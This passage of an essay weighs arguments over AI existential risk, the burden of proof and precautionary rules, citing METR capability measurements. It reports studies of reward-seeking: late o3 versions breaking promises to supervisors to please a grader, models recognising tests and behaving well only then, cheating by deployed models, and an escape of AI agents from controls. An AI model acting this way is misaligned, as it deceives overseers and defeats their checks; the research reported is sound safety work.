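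The same distinction applies to insiders who offer reassurance. An engineer can report that a model passed all the company's tests, but if the engineer adds that its successors will be safe too, we need to ask what supports that claim, just as XiXiDu asked SIAI. Owning shares in the company or having a quarrel with it may also affect what insiders say, in either direction. The best protection is to ask which of their statements someone else could check, for example against the company's test results.

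### Sources for the claim that the research is safe

People who say that the research is safe also need to give a source, and they have had trouble doing so. In his 2010 essay, Goertzel supported his doubts by naming well-informed people who did not accept the Scary Idea, including Hanson, Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Readers on LessWrong asked for a reference for Bostrom's view. One produced a paper in which Bostrom urges caution, but another pointed out that Goertzel urged caution too, so the paper didn't show whether Bostrom thought disaster was probable. Another commenter recalled that Bostrom had put the risk at about 20 percent if AI were developed by 2100. That would support Goertzel, since 20 percent is not "highly likely", but the commenter was citing the figure from memory.

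Goertzel's own reasons were often intuitions. In the 2012 dialogue, he and Muehlhauser discussed a superintelligence whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel suspected that such a system was impossible, because a real mind that interacted with the world and could revise its goals would drift away from such a stupid goal. He called the goal "out of sync with the Cosmos". He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this and added, correctly, that SIAI had none for the opposite view. He said he would give up his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity, but if it was only his intuition against someone else's, he would probably follow his own.

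Other people who are less worried have offered better sources. Barnett and colleagues cite the behaviour of models that millions of people use every day, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite the history of electricity and the performance of medical software in hospitals. Anyone can check this evidence, but it concerns present models and how quickly organisations adopt new technology. Using it to show that a superintelligence would be safe takes further premises, and "no technology has ever wiped us out" is no better an answer than "read LessWrong" when a reader asks for them.

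Someone who only doubts the danger has less to prove than someone who asserts that the research is safe. Goertzel often only expressed doubt, for example about how a hard takeoff would turn out, and saying that you don't know something requires no source. But he also claimed that giving up AGI would be a serious mistake and that AGI may be our best hope of surviving the century. Those claims are as large as SIAI's, and he didn't set out a formal argument for them either.

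## What tests of existing AI systems show

When XiXiDu asked for experimental evidence in 2010, no AI system could have supplied much of it. Researchers now routinely test AI models, so parts of the argument for disaster no longer have to rest on theory. Tests can measure how fast AI ability is rising and how much AI contributes to AI research, and can show whether training gives models goals their developers did not intend.

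### How fast ability is rising

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can do. It pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the estimate comes from fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

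P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>),

where b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed at 75 percent of 9-hour tasks and 25 percent of 81-hour tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. If this growth, roughly tenfold a year, continued for another year, the longest horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

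A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in 27 hours, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a computer can check. The people METR times are professionals, but they are new to the project, and METR thinks an employee who knew it well would usually be faster.

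Two analyses from outside METR have checked its method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so early progress through that range was easier than it looked. For longer tasks, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found the trend more reliable than any single horizon figure. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but errors in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

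METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while it rated those of a year earlier clearly below it.

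Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that by September the best models should have succeeded 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. OpenAI's data on its own researchers' tasks imply a figure of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times lower. The 80 percent standard may explain some of this gap. If more than a fifth of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible as described, no model could meet that standard at any task length. But Naam is right that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

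These results strongly support the premise that AI ability will keep rising, at least on tasks where a computer can check the answer. They support less strongly the claim that AI will soon surpass people at strategy and persuasion, the skills in Carlsmith's argument, because METR's main tasks don't test either one.

### AI that does AI research

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results.

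The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the figures OpenAI released two months later. From March to October, the success rate of the company's AI agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of this improvement may have come from OpenAI's researchers learning which tasks to give the agents, rather than from better models. The agents' abilities are also very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks that involved running finished models.

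Anthropic estimates that in August its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings of the work, which is a reason for some caution.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving as a result. METR tried to estimate this from Anthropic's internal data. In the 19 months to October 2025, AI had advanced at a fairly steady rate. Since then, METR estimates, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast on clearly defined tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI assistance explains most of the increase. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, and other changes at the company could account for some of the increase.

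Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Some readers still changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI will probably outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A few months earlier, even the member of their group who expected the fastest progress gave this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

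For an intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI has to speed up research again by enough to keep the process going, which is roughly what Chalmers's proportionality thesis assumes. A one-time doubling of research speed would only fit ten years of progress into five. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Past acceleration may also not extend to all research. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and have deliberately trained their models to do better.

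### Goals that nobody intended

Language models could learn unintended goals in training, like the agent that went to where the coin used to be. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

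*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish models that serve users from models that seek reward. Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. A model that serves users should write in the style its documents attribute to users, while a reward-seeking model should write in the style attributed to the grader.

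To check that the method worked, the researchers trained three versions of another model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which was which.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a single training run that aimed to increase its abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents instead put users in conflict with OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training.

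Programming style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. They gave o3 a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. One set of documents had taught it that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set had taught it the reverse. They ran each combination about 300 times.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
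|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended much more on what the grader was supposed to reward. In its written reasoning, it often stated the choice explicitly and sometimes acknowledged that the developers wanted something else.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* offers a partial explanation of how such a tendency could spread without anyone rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. In its simplest form, if z is how much of a trait an attempt shows and w is how strongly training reinforces that attempt, the average of z changes in one round by

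Cov(w, z) / average w.

The covariance between reinforcement and a trait, Cov(w, z), is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to get more reinforcement, whether or not the trait is the reason. Suppose half of a model's attempts show some habit, and each round of training reinforces those attempts 1.2 times as strongly as the rest. After one round, about 55 percent of attempts show the habit, and after ten rounds 86 percent do. In a simple simulation, a trait correlated with good answers spread even though it played no part in the reward. It became less common when the correlation was negative, and a trait that no attempt showed could not spread.

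Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training would be enough to prevent reward-seeking. This challenges Thorstad, who expects training in more varied settings to make unintended goals rarer and milder. Such training should remove a habit like going to one particular spot, because the habit fails elsewhere. But finding out what the grader rewards works wherever there is a grader, and a model that does it well can score as highly as one that shares its developers' aims. The o3 experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it compared stages of one training run and didn't test how the variety of training affects reward-seeking.

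### Evidence on the other side

The o3 versions that broke their promises were not the product OpenAI released, and they had received no safety training. How much safety training would have changed the result is unknown. More encouragingly, the late version usually broke its promise before it was trained on any documents, but did so only 9 percent of the time after training on documents that said the grader rewarded honesty. Developers decide what their graders reward, so they have considerable influence over what a reward-seeking model does. However, the model's good behaviour depends on the presence of a competent grader, so the model is not very trustworthy.

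Training can also give a model the intended priorities, at least in small matters. Højmark and colleagues trained one version of a model to please users, and it followed users' preferences over the grader's. Other researchers have told models during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it no longer conflicts with their instructions. This partly reduces the side effects of rewarding models for cheating, but models trained this way can still pick up bad habits.

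Critics often object that such tests are contrived, since nobody outside a laboratory trains a model on thousands of false memos about what its grader likes, and the experiment covered mostly programming. That is a good reason not to use the 87 percent figure as an estimate of how often models break promises in ordinary use. But it does little to weaken the comparison between early and late versions, because both went through the same artificial procedure and responded very differently.

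Some evidence also comes from less artificial situations. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's finding that it detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. They also cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of taking a grader into account, though neither its instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned one. Nobody staged the incident that led OpenAI to pause training in September. But real incidents have no comparison group, so their causes are harder to work out.

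None of these models tried to disempower anybody. The results support the premise that training can produce unintended goals, and they show one way this happens, but they don't show that such goals would be as extreme as Thorstad's "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" requires.

### How far a result should move a reader

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a far more capable AI, trained by today's methods, would have goals dangerous to humanity, and Omar thinks the chance is 60 percent. They read that late versions of o3 sided with the grader more often than early versions did. Both think this result was 80 percent likely if such an AI would have dangerous goals and 40 percent likely if it would not. All these numbers are invented.

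By Bayes' rule, each should multiply the odds of the claim by 80/40, or 2. This raises Ana's odds from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18 percent, and Omar's from 3:2 to 3:1, a probability of 75 percent.

| | Before | After the result | After four such results | If the result had been the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 18% | 64% | 4% |
| Omar | 60% | 75% | 96% | 33% |

Both have updated correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 50 to 57 percentage points. They started from different views of everything else that bears on the question, such as how varied possible minds are and how much developers can control, and one experiment on o3 can't settle all of that.

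More evidence would reduce disagreement about whether this research is dangerous, but only if the studies are independent. Four studies of the same training run might share the same flaw, and would then count for little more than one.

The last column matters for the dispute over falsifiability. If late versions had not sided more with the grader, Ana and Omar should both have become less worried. If someone would have treated that outcome as further proof of danger, perhaps because a clever model would hide its aims, they can't also count the actual result as evidence. Likewise, a sceptic who dismisses every worrying result as contrived can't count the reassuring ones as evidence of safety.

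People can also disagree about the estimates of 80 and 40 percent. A critic might say that such an artificial procedure would probably have given this result however safe future systems turn out to be, and raise the 40 percent to 75. The result would then multiply Ana's odds by only 1.07, raising her probability from 10 percent to less than 11. This disagreement is more useful than one about the final probability because researchers could investigate it by repeating the experiment on models that have had safety training, or on tasks other than programming.

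New evidence can also mislead people who take it too literally. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, METR had measured a new model at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". But METR had few long tasks, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is quite close to her original forecast, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks by then.

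### What tests cannot show

A test shows how a particular system behaved in particular situations. Using it to predict how a stronger system will behave requires some reason to think the results carry over. The o3 results are better evidence than a single measurement because they form a trend. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to keep growing as companies do more reinforcement learning, but developers might find a way to train it out. A much stronger model may also face choices that no current model has had, such as whether to take control of a system that people could not take back.

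Testers also need to know whether a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report by Bengio and colleagues, warns that models can change their behaviour in response to context, which makes safety testing harder. Højmark and colleagues taught o3 its false beliefs through documents partly because a capable model that sees the grader's preference in its instructions may recognise a test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want.

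A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model would behave badly in 10 percent of real situations, but it recognises 95 out of 100 tests and behaves well in all of those. Only the other five tests are informative. The chance that it also behaves well in all five is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 percent, so the testers will more likely than not see a perfect score. If it could not recognise tests at all, its chance of a perfect score would be about 1 in 38,000. (The numbers are again invented.)

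Researchers can also examine a model's internal patterns, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic found that these patterns in Claude Fable 5 differed between training environments that are easy to cheat in and ones that are not. When researchers interfered with the pattern connected with graders, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Researchers still have to interpret the patterns correctly, however, and they can only look for the ones they have thought of.

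Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety is harder to demonstrate than ability. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but if the model accepts almost any input, no finite set of tests can show that it will never do something. Aviation has the same difficulty but can draw on long records of failures and well-understood physics. AI has neither, so Navaie would not copy aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and asks instead for evidence that outsiders can check. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28 percent, but that would still be low for research on which safety may depend.

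### Acting early or waiting

Governments have to decide how to respond before all these questions are settled. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems are becoming more capable quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may allow harm to happen first. More than 100 experts contributed to their report, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated members of its advisory panel, so the concern extends beyond one side of the dispute.

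The work on o3 shows how slowly evidence can arrive. METR published its measurement of o3 in April 2025, and the study of the model's reward-seeking appeared 15 months later. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the longest time horizon grows about 18-fold in that period. By the time the study appeared, companies were using far more capable models, and a government that wanted the same evidence about those models would have had to wait again.

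Governments can do harm by restricting AI too early or too late. A government that had banned large language models in 2019 would have prevented little harm and lost a great deal, including most of the research described here. But if Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 is right, a government that asks for several more years of data may get it only after AI has taken over most AI research. The dilemma is less severe for measures that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, because they are useful even if the danger turns out to be small.

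Part of the delay also comes from limited disclosure rather than the difficulty of the science. Anthropic already has the evidence that METR found most informative, but the public doesn't. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants companies to compete over how much they publish. Mowshowitz, who is far more worried about AI than Naam, wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

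## Who has to prove what before research goes ahead

While the evidence is incomplete, either developers may continue until someone shows that their work is dangerous, or they must wait until they have shown that it is safe. People often confuse the question of which rule to adopt with the question of whether disaster is likely.

Suppose your neighbour wants to launch a home-made rocket from the garden next door. If you claim that it will probably hit your house, you need to give reasons, or people don't have to believe you. Even if you have no reasons, your neighbour may still have to show you the design or find an empty field before launching, because the house at risk is yours and you never agreed to the launch. Equally, if your neighbour fails to show that the rocket is safe, that doesn't make it likely to hit your house.

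Both mistakes turn up in the dispute about AI. Goertzel asked Anna Salamon for a reason to believe that disaster was almost certain, and her last answer, as he remembered it, was only a reason to be careful. The opposite mistake appeared in the debate over a California bill that would have made developers assess, before releasing a powerful model, whether it could cause mass casualties or similar harm. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes an industry group, the Chamber of Progress, which complained that the bill would force developers "to engage in speculative fiction" about threats with "no basis in reality". But the assessment was meant to find out whether the threats had a basis in reality, so a lack of proof that a model is dangerous is a poor reason for not doing it.

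The practical burden determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a government might tolerate a 1 in 100,000 chance of an AI system escaping human control, while the evidence is compatible with any figure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. Even if everyone believes the same things about the system, it stays in the laboratory if the developer has to show that the risk is below the limit, and the developer can go ahead if the government has to show that the risk is above it.

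Someone who wants to put this burden on developers still has to give some reason for concern. Otherwise anyone could stop any research by inventing a danger, such as Thorstad's dictator called Carol. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea set a modest standard in 2011, when it held that states must take precautions against damage from seabed mining where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. The surveys of AI researchers, the experiments on o3 and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are surely plausible indications of a risk, though they fall far short of showing that disaster is probable.

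### Precautionary and proactionary rules

The best-known rule for such cases is the precautionary principle, which has many versions. Governments adopted a weak one in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, it forbids states to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for putting off "cost-effective measures". It does not require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

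A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists wrote a stronger version in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They wanted precautions whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, with "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public," carrying the burden of proof. They left out Rio's condition that the damage must be serious or irreversible. They also wanted an open and democratic process that considers every alternative, including doing nothing (the full statement appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*). The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) set a stricter rule for the meantime, that an activity "should not proceed" if people don't fully understand its potential adverse effects.

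The philosopher Max More, a founder of the movement that hopes to overcome human limits through technology, takes the opposite view in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). He argues that the freedom to innovate is valuable, even critical, to humanity, and that the burden of proof "therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". Under his principle, they must count the benefits people would lose, deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and restrict an activity only if the harm is both severe and significantly probable. More thinks that if people had widely applied the precautionary principle, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

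The value of a freedom doesn't by itself justify More's "therefore". The freedom to drive is also valuable, but in nearly every country people must pass a test before they may drive alone, because they could kill somebody else. More's historical examples are technologies whose harms society could survive and correct. X-rays burned and killed some early users, and later ones learned to shield themselves. For harms like these, More prefers compensation and repair to prohibition, and he admires the common law for making people pay for injuries they could have foreseen. But nobody would be left to compensate after human extinction, and a company worth $1 trillion that did $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it.

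The proactionary principle also has conflicting implications for AI. One clause puts known threats ahead of hypothetical ones, and another puts irreversible harms ahead of temporary ones. Losing control of a superintelligence is both hypothetical and irreversible, and More doesn't explain which clause should take priority.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes the position furthest from More's. He holds that the makers of advanced AI must show it is safe, as makers of other dangerous products do, and that nobody else has to show it is dangerous. One argument for this is that developers know most about their systems. Druzin and colleagues trace this reasoning to Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice, who wrote in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information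 about it. AI companies fit this description, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence showed.

Developers have the strongest motive to find their systems safe. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares them to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes did not cause cancer. This motive is a good reason to have someone else judge the evidence, but a weaker reason to make developers produce it, since tobacco companies produced plenty of research. A burden of proof on developers therefore protects the public only if an outsider can examine their evidence and reject it.

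Yampolskiy adds that complex software may never reach a sufficient level of safety, even in principle. If he is right, requiring proof of safety before research goes ahead would amount to a permanent ban, and people who support the requirement should be prepared to defend the ban.

### Unequal mistakes

Price justifies an unequal burden more generally, on the grounds that one mistake can be much worse than the other. Criminal courts require strong proof of guilt because they consider it worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Emergency doctors admit patients on weak evidence, even though many turn out to be fine, because sending home one person with a heart attack could be fatal.

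The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, m the cost of failing to act if it is real, and c the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is better on average when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × c, which is the same as

p > c / (c + m).

The ratios in the following table are illustrative, except for the ten. That number comes from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

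| Decision | Worse mistake | How many times as bad | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award damages in a civil case | Neither | 1 | 50% |
| Convict someone of a crime | Convicting an innocent person | 10 | 91% |
| Admit a patient with chest pain | Sending home a heart attack | 50 | 2% |
| Restrict an AI project | Allowing a catastrophe | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The stakes affect how likely something must be before people act on it, but they don't change the evidence for it. A doctor may admit a patient with a 2 percent chance of a heart attack without believing the patient is having one, and a jury that acquits at 80 percent may well think the defendant is guilty. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set aside concerns about existential risk from AI must meet an exceedingly high standard. That is right for a government that plans to ignore the danger, but a scientist who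 merely thinks the danger is small needs good reasons, not near-certainty.

The last row of the table is also much less well supported than the others. It depends on the assumptions that the restriction would prevent the catastrophe and that a needless restriction would be a thousandth as bad as the catastrophe. Goertzel and More would consider a needless restriction far worse than that because of the deaths that better technology could prevent. If it were a tenth as bad as the catastrophe, the threshold would rise from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent, which is above the median estimate of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

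### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks a strong precautionary rule can't guide anyone, and he calls the principle "literally paralyzing" (*Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, 2003). He accepts that it is sensible to wear seat belts and to spend money on preventing unlikely disasters, but he objects that every option carries risks. Keeping a new drug off the market, for example, protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with their disease. A rule that forbids any step that might cause serious harm therefore forbids both approving the drug and holding it back.

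Both building highly capable AI and delaying it could lead to deaths. If regulators must avoid any decision that could lead to deaths, they can neither permit the research nor stop it.

Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this mainly because they look at only some of the risks. For example, they dislike losses much more than they like gains of the same size, so they give more weight to the lives a technology might take than to the lives it might save. This may well explain why the rule is popular, but it doesn't show that weighing lives this way is a mistake. Many people believe killing someone is worse than failing to rescue someone, and they can give moral reasons for it.

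In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the legal scholar Noah Sachs (2011) objects that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that hardly anybody holds, in which the government must regulate every "possible" risk, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. In Sachs's own version, the government presumes that it should regulate an activity that poses serious threats, and whoever wants to carry it out has to overcome that presumption. They do this by meeting whatever standard the legislature has set, and don't have to show that there is no risk.

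American law already works this way for new medicines and in many other areas. Pesticide makers may have to submit more than 100 studies and tests. To get a permit to run a large factory, a company must use computer models to show that its emissions won't break air quality limits. These industries pay a good deal to comply, but they continue to operate. Sachs adds that until an applicant has met the standard, regulators could allow part of an activity or restrict where it happens, rather than ban it. For AI, that might mean letting a company train a model only on computers with no connection to the internet.

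Sachs shows that putting the burden of proof on developers need not paralyse anyone. But this leaves Sunstein's problem to the legislature, which must still weigh the harms of AI against the harms of doing without it when deciding how much risk to accept. Sachs thinks legislators should settle such questions democratically, and that critics expect too much from a short principle when they want it to settle them. He also allows for a law that would require the applicant to prove that the benefits exceed the harms.

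Another option is to apply the rule only to the worst dangers. The philosopher Rupert Read defends such a version in the University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take?*, placing the burden of proof on people who advocate actions that could cause widespread harm. Sunstein himself proposed something similar in *Laws of Fear* (2005), an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Druzin and colleagues argue that this principle would justify regulating AI, and they are probably right about modest regulation. But as Sachs points out, Sunstein required that the cost not be huge and that it not take resources from more pressing problems. Reporting incidents and containing experimental models would meet these conditions, though a worldwide halt to advanced AI might not.

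Goertzel could still object that both courses risk catastrophe, since AGI might prevent some disasters. The best answer is that waiting is easier to reverse than building. People who wait a year can still build the system afterwards if they survive, but if they build it and lose control, they may never get another choice. This argument supports a one-year pause much better than a permanent ban, because the risks of living without the technology add up while the advantage of keeping the choice open shrinks.

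Ahteensuu (2007) reviewed three common objections to the precautionary principle: that it is vague, incoherent, or harmful. He found that they defeat only implausible versions of the principle, and concluded that the burden of proof remains with people who reject it. That conclusion goes too far, because showing that three objections to a rule fail does not give a reason to adopt it.

### What a developer could prove

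John Hathcock, who worked for a trade association of food supplement makers, called proof of safety "an impossible burden" in the subtitle of his 2000 article *The Precautionary Principle*. He argued that regulators were asking companies to establish the "absence of harm" beyond any uncertainty. He is right that no amount of research can do that, but other standards of proof are available.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators list the ways AI could do great damage and set a numerical limit on the risk of each. Developers would have to make a proactive case that their activities keep the risk below that limit. The paper gives limits of 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock, but only as illustrations.

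The limits have no stated time period, and the choice of period greatly affects the total risk. If ten companies each ran a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing control every year for fifty years, the total risk would be about half a percent.

It is also hard to see how a company could show that it had met the limit. To establish such a figure with 95 percent confidence from trials alone, it would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, and no company can run trials in which a failure would end the world. Engineers in other industries get around this by estimating how often each part of a system fails and combining the results. Wasil and colleagues cite nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect serious damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. The world's commercial reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered such damage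 (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one in every 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because these were older designs, but nuclear engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large AI model.

The calculation may also contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about particle colliders in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a company calculates the risk of disaster as 1 in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand is seriously flawed, and the risk in those cases is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the company's figure. When a claimed risk is very small, nearly all of the real risk comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong, so regulators would learn more from having a second team check the reasoning than from getting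 an even lower estimate.

A developer could more realistically prove something narrower, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. A structured argument for this, backed by evidence, is called a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and others, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy although it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the easiest to support and was enough for the chatbots of 2023, but it gets weaker as models improve. The escape of OpenAI's agents weakened the second, at least for the controls in use at the time. Companies will therefore have to rely more on showing that a model is trustworthy, which is the hardest of these claims to test.

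Wasil and colleagues suggest one way to test whether a developer can detect deception from a model's internal workings. Someone trains a large number of models, some to follow instructions always and others to follow them only when they infer that an overseer is paying attention. All the models behave identically on the test questions, so the developer has to pick out the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings. If the developer can't detect deception that somebody planted on purpose, there is little reason to trust the same methods on a model whose aims nobody knows. In 2024 the paper reported that no study of models' internal workings had yet found anything that would add much to a case for safety. Anthropic's later work on the patterns connected with graders is a step towards a reliable lie detector, but still a long way from one.

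### The bomb, the gene and the collider

Researchers have faced the possibility of an unprecedented disaster before. In July 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley on building an atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely, and physicists went on checking the calculation during the war. The report usually cited today, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded. They found that the burning air would always lose energy through radiation faster than the reaction could supply it, but they still recommended more work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory basis in experiments.

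The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a 1959 article that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, had been prepared to give up the bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe later denied that anyone had ever found such a probability, since the calculations ruled the event out. If Compton did set a limit, he and a few colleagues chose it in secret on behalf of more than two billion people.

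The people who wanted to build the atomic bomb took on the burden of showing that it would not destroy the world. They did so in the middle of a war, with physics that still holds. In 1954, physicists at the same laboratory made a mistake that shows how such a calculation can go wrong. They expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout poisoned Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

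Biologists had no such calculation. By 1974 they could move genes from one species into another, and some feared they might create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July of that year, Paul Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked colleagues around the world to hold off on the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next.

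They recommended letting most of the work resume without requiring proof that it was harmless, under safeguards that matched the suspected danger. These ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They wanted to postpone a few kinds of experiment. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded, and it loosened them over the following years as experiments failed to reveal any special danger.

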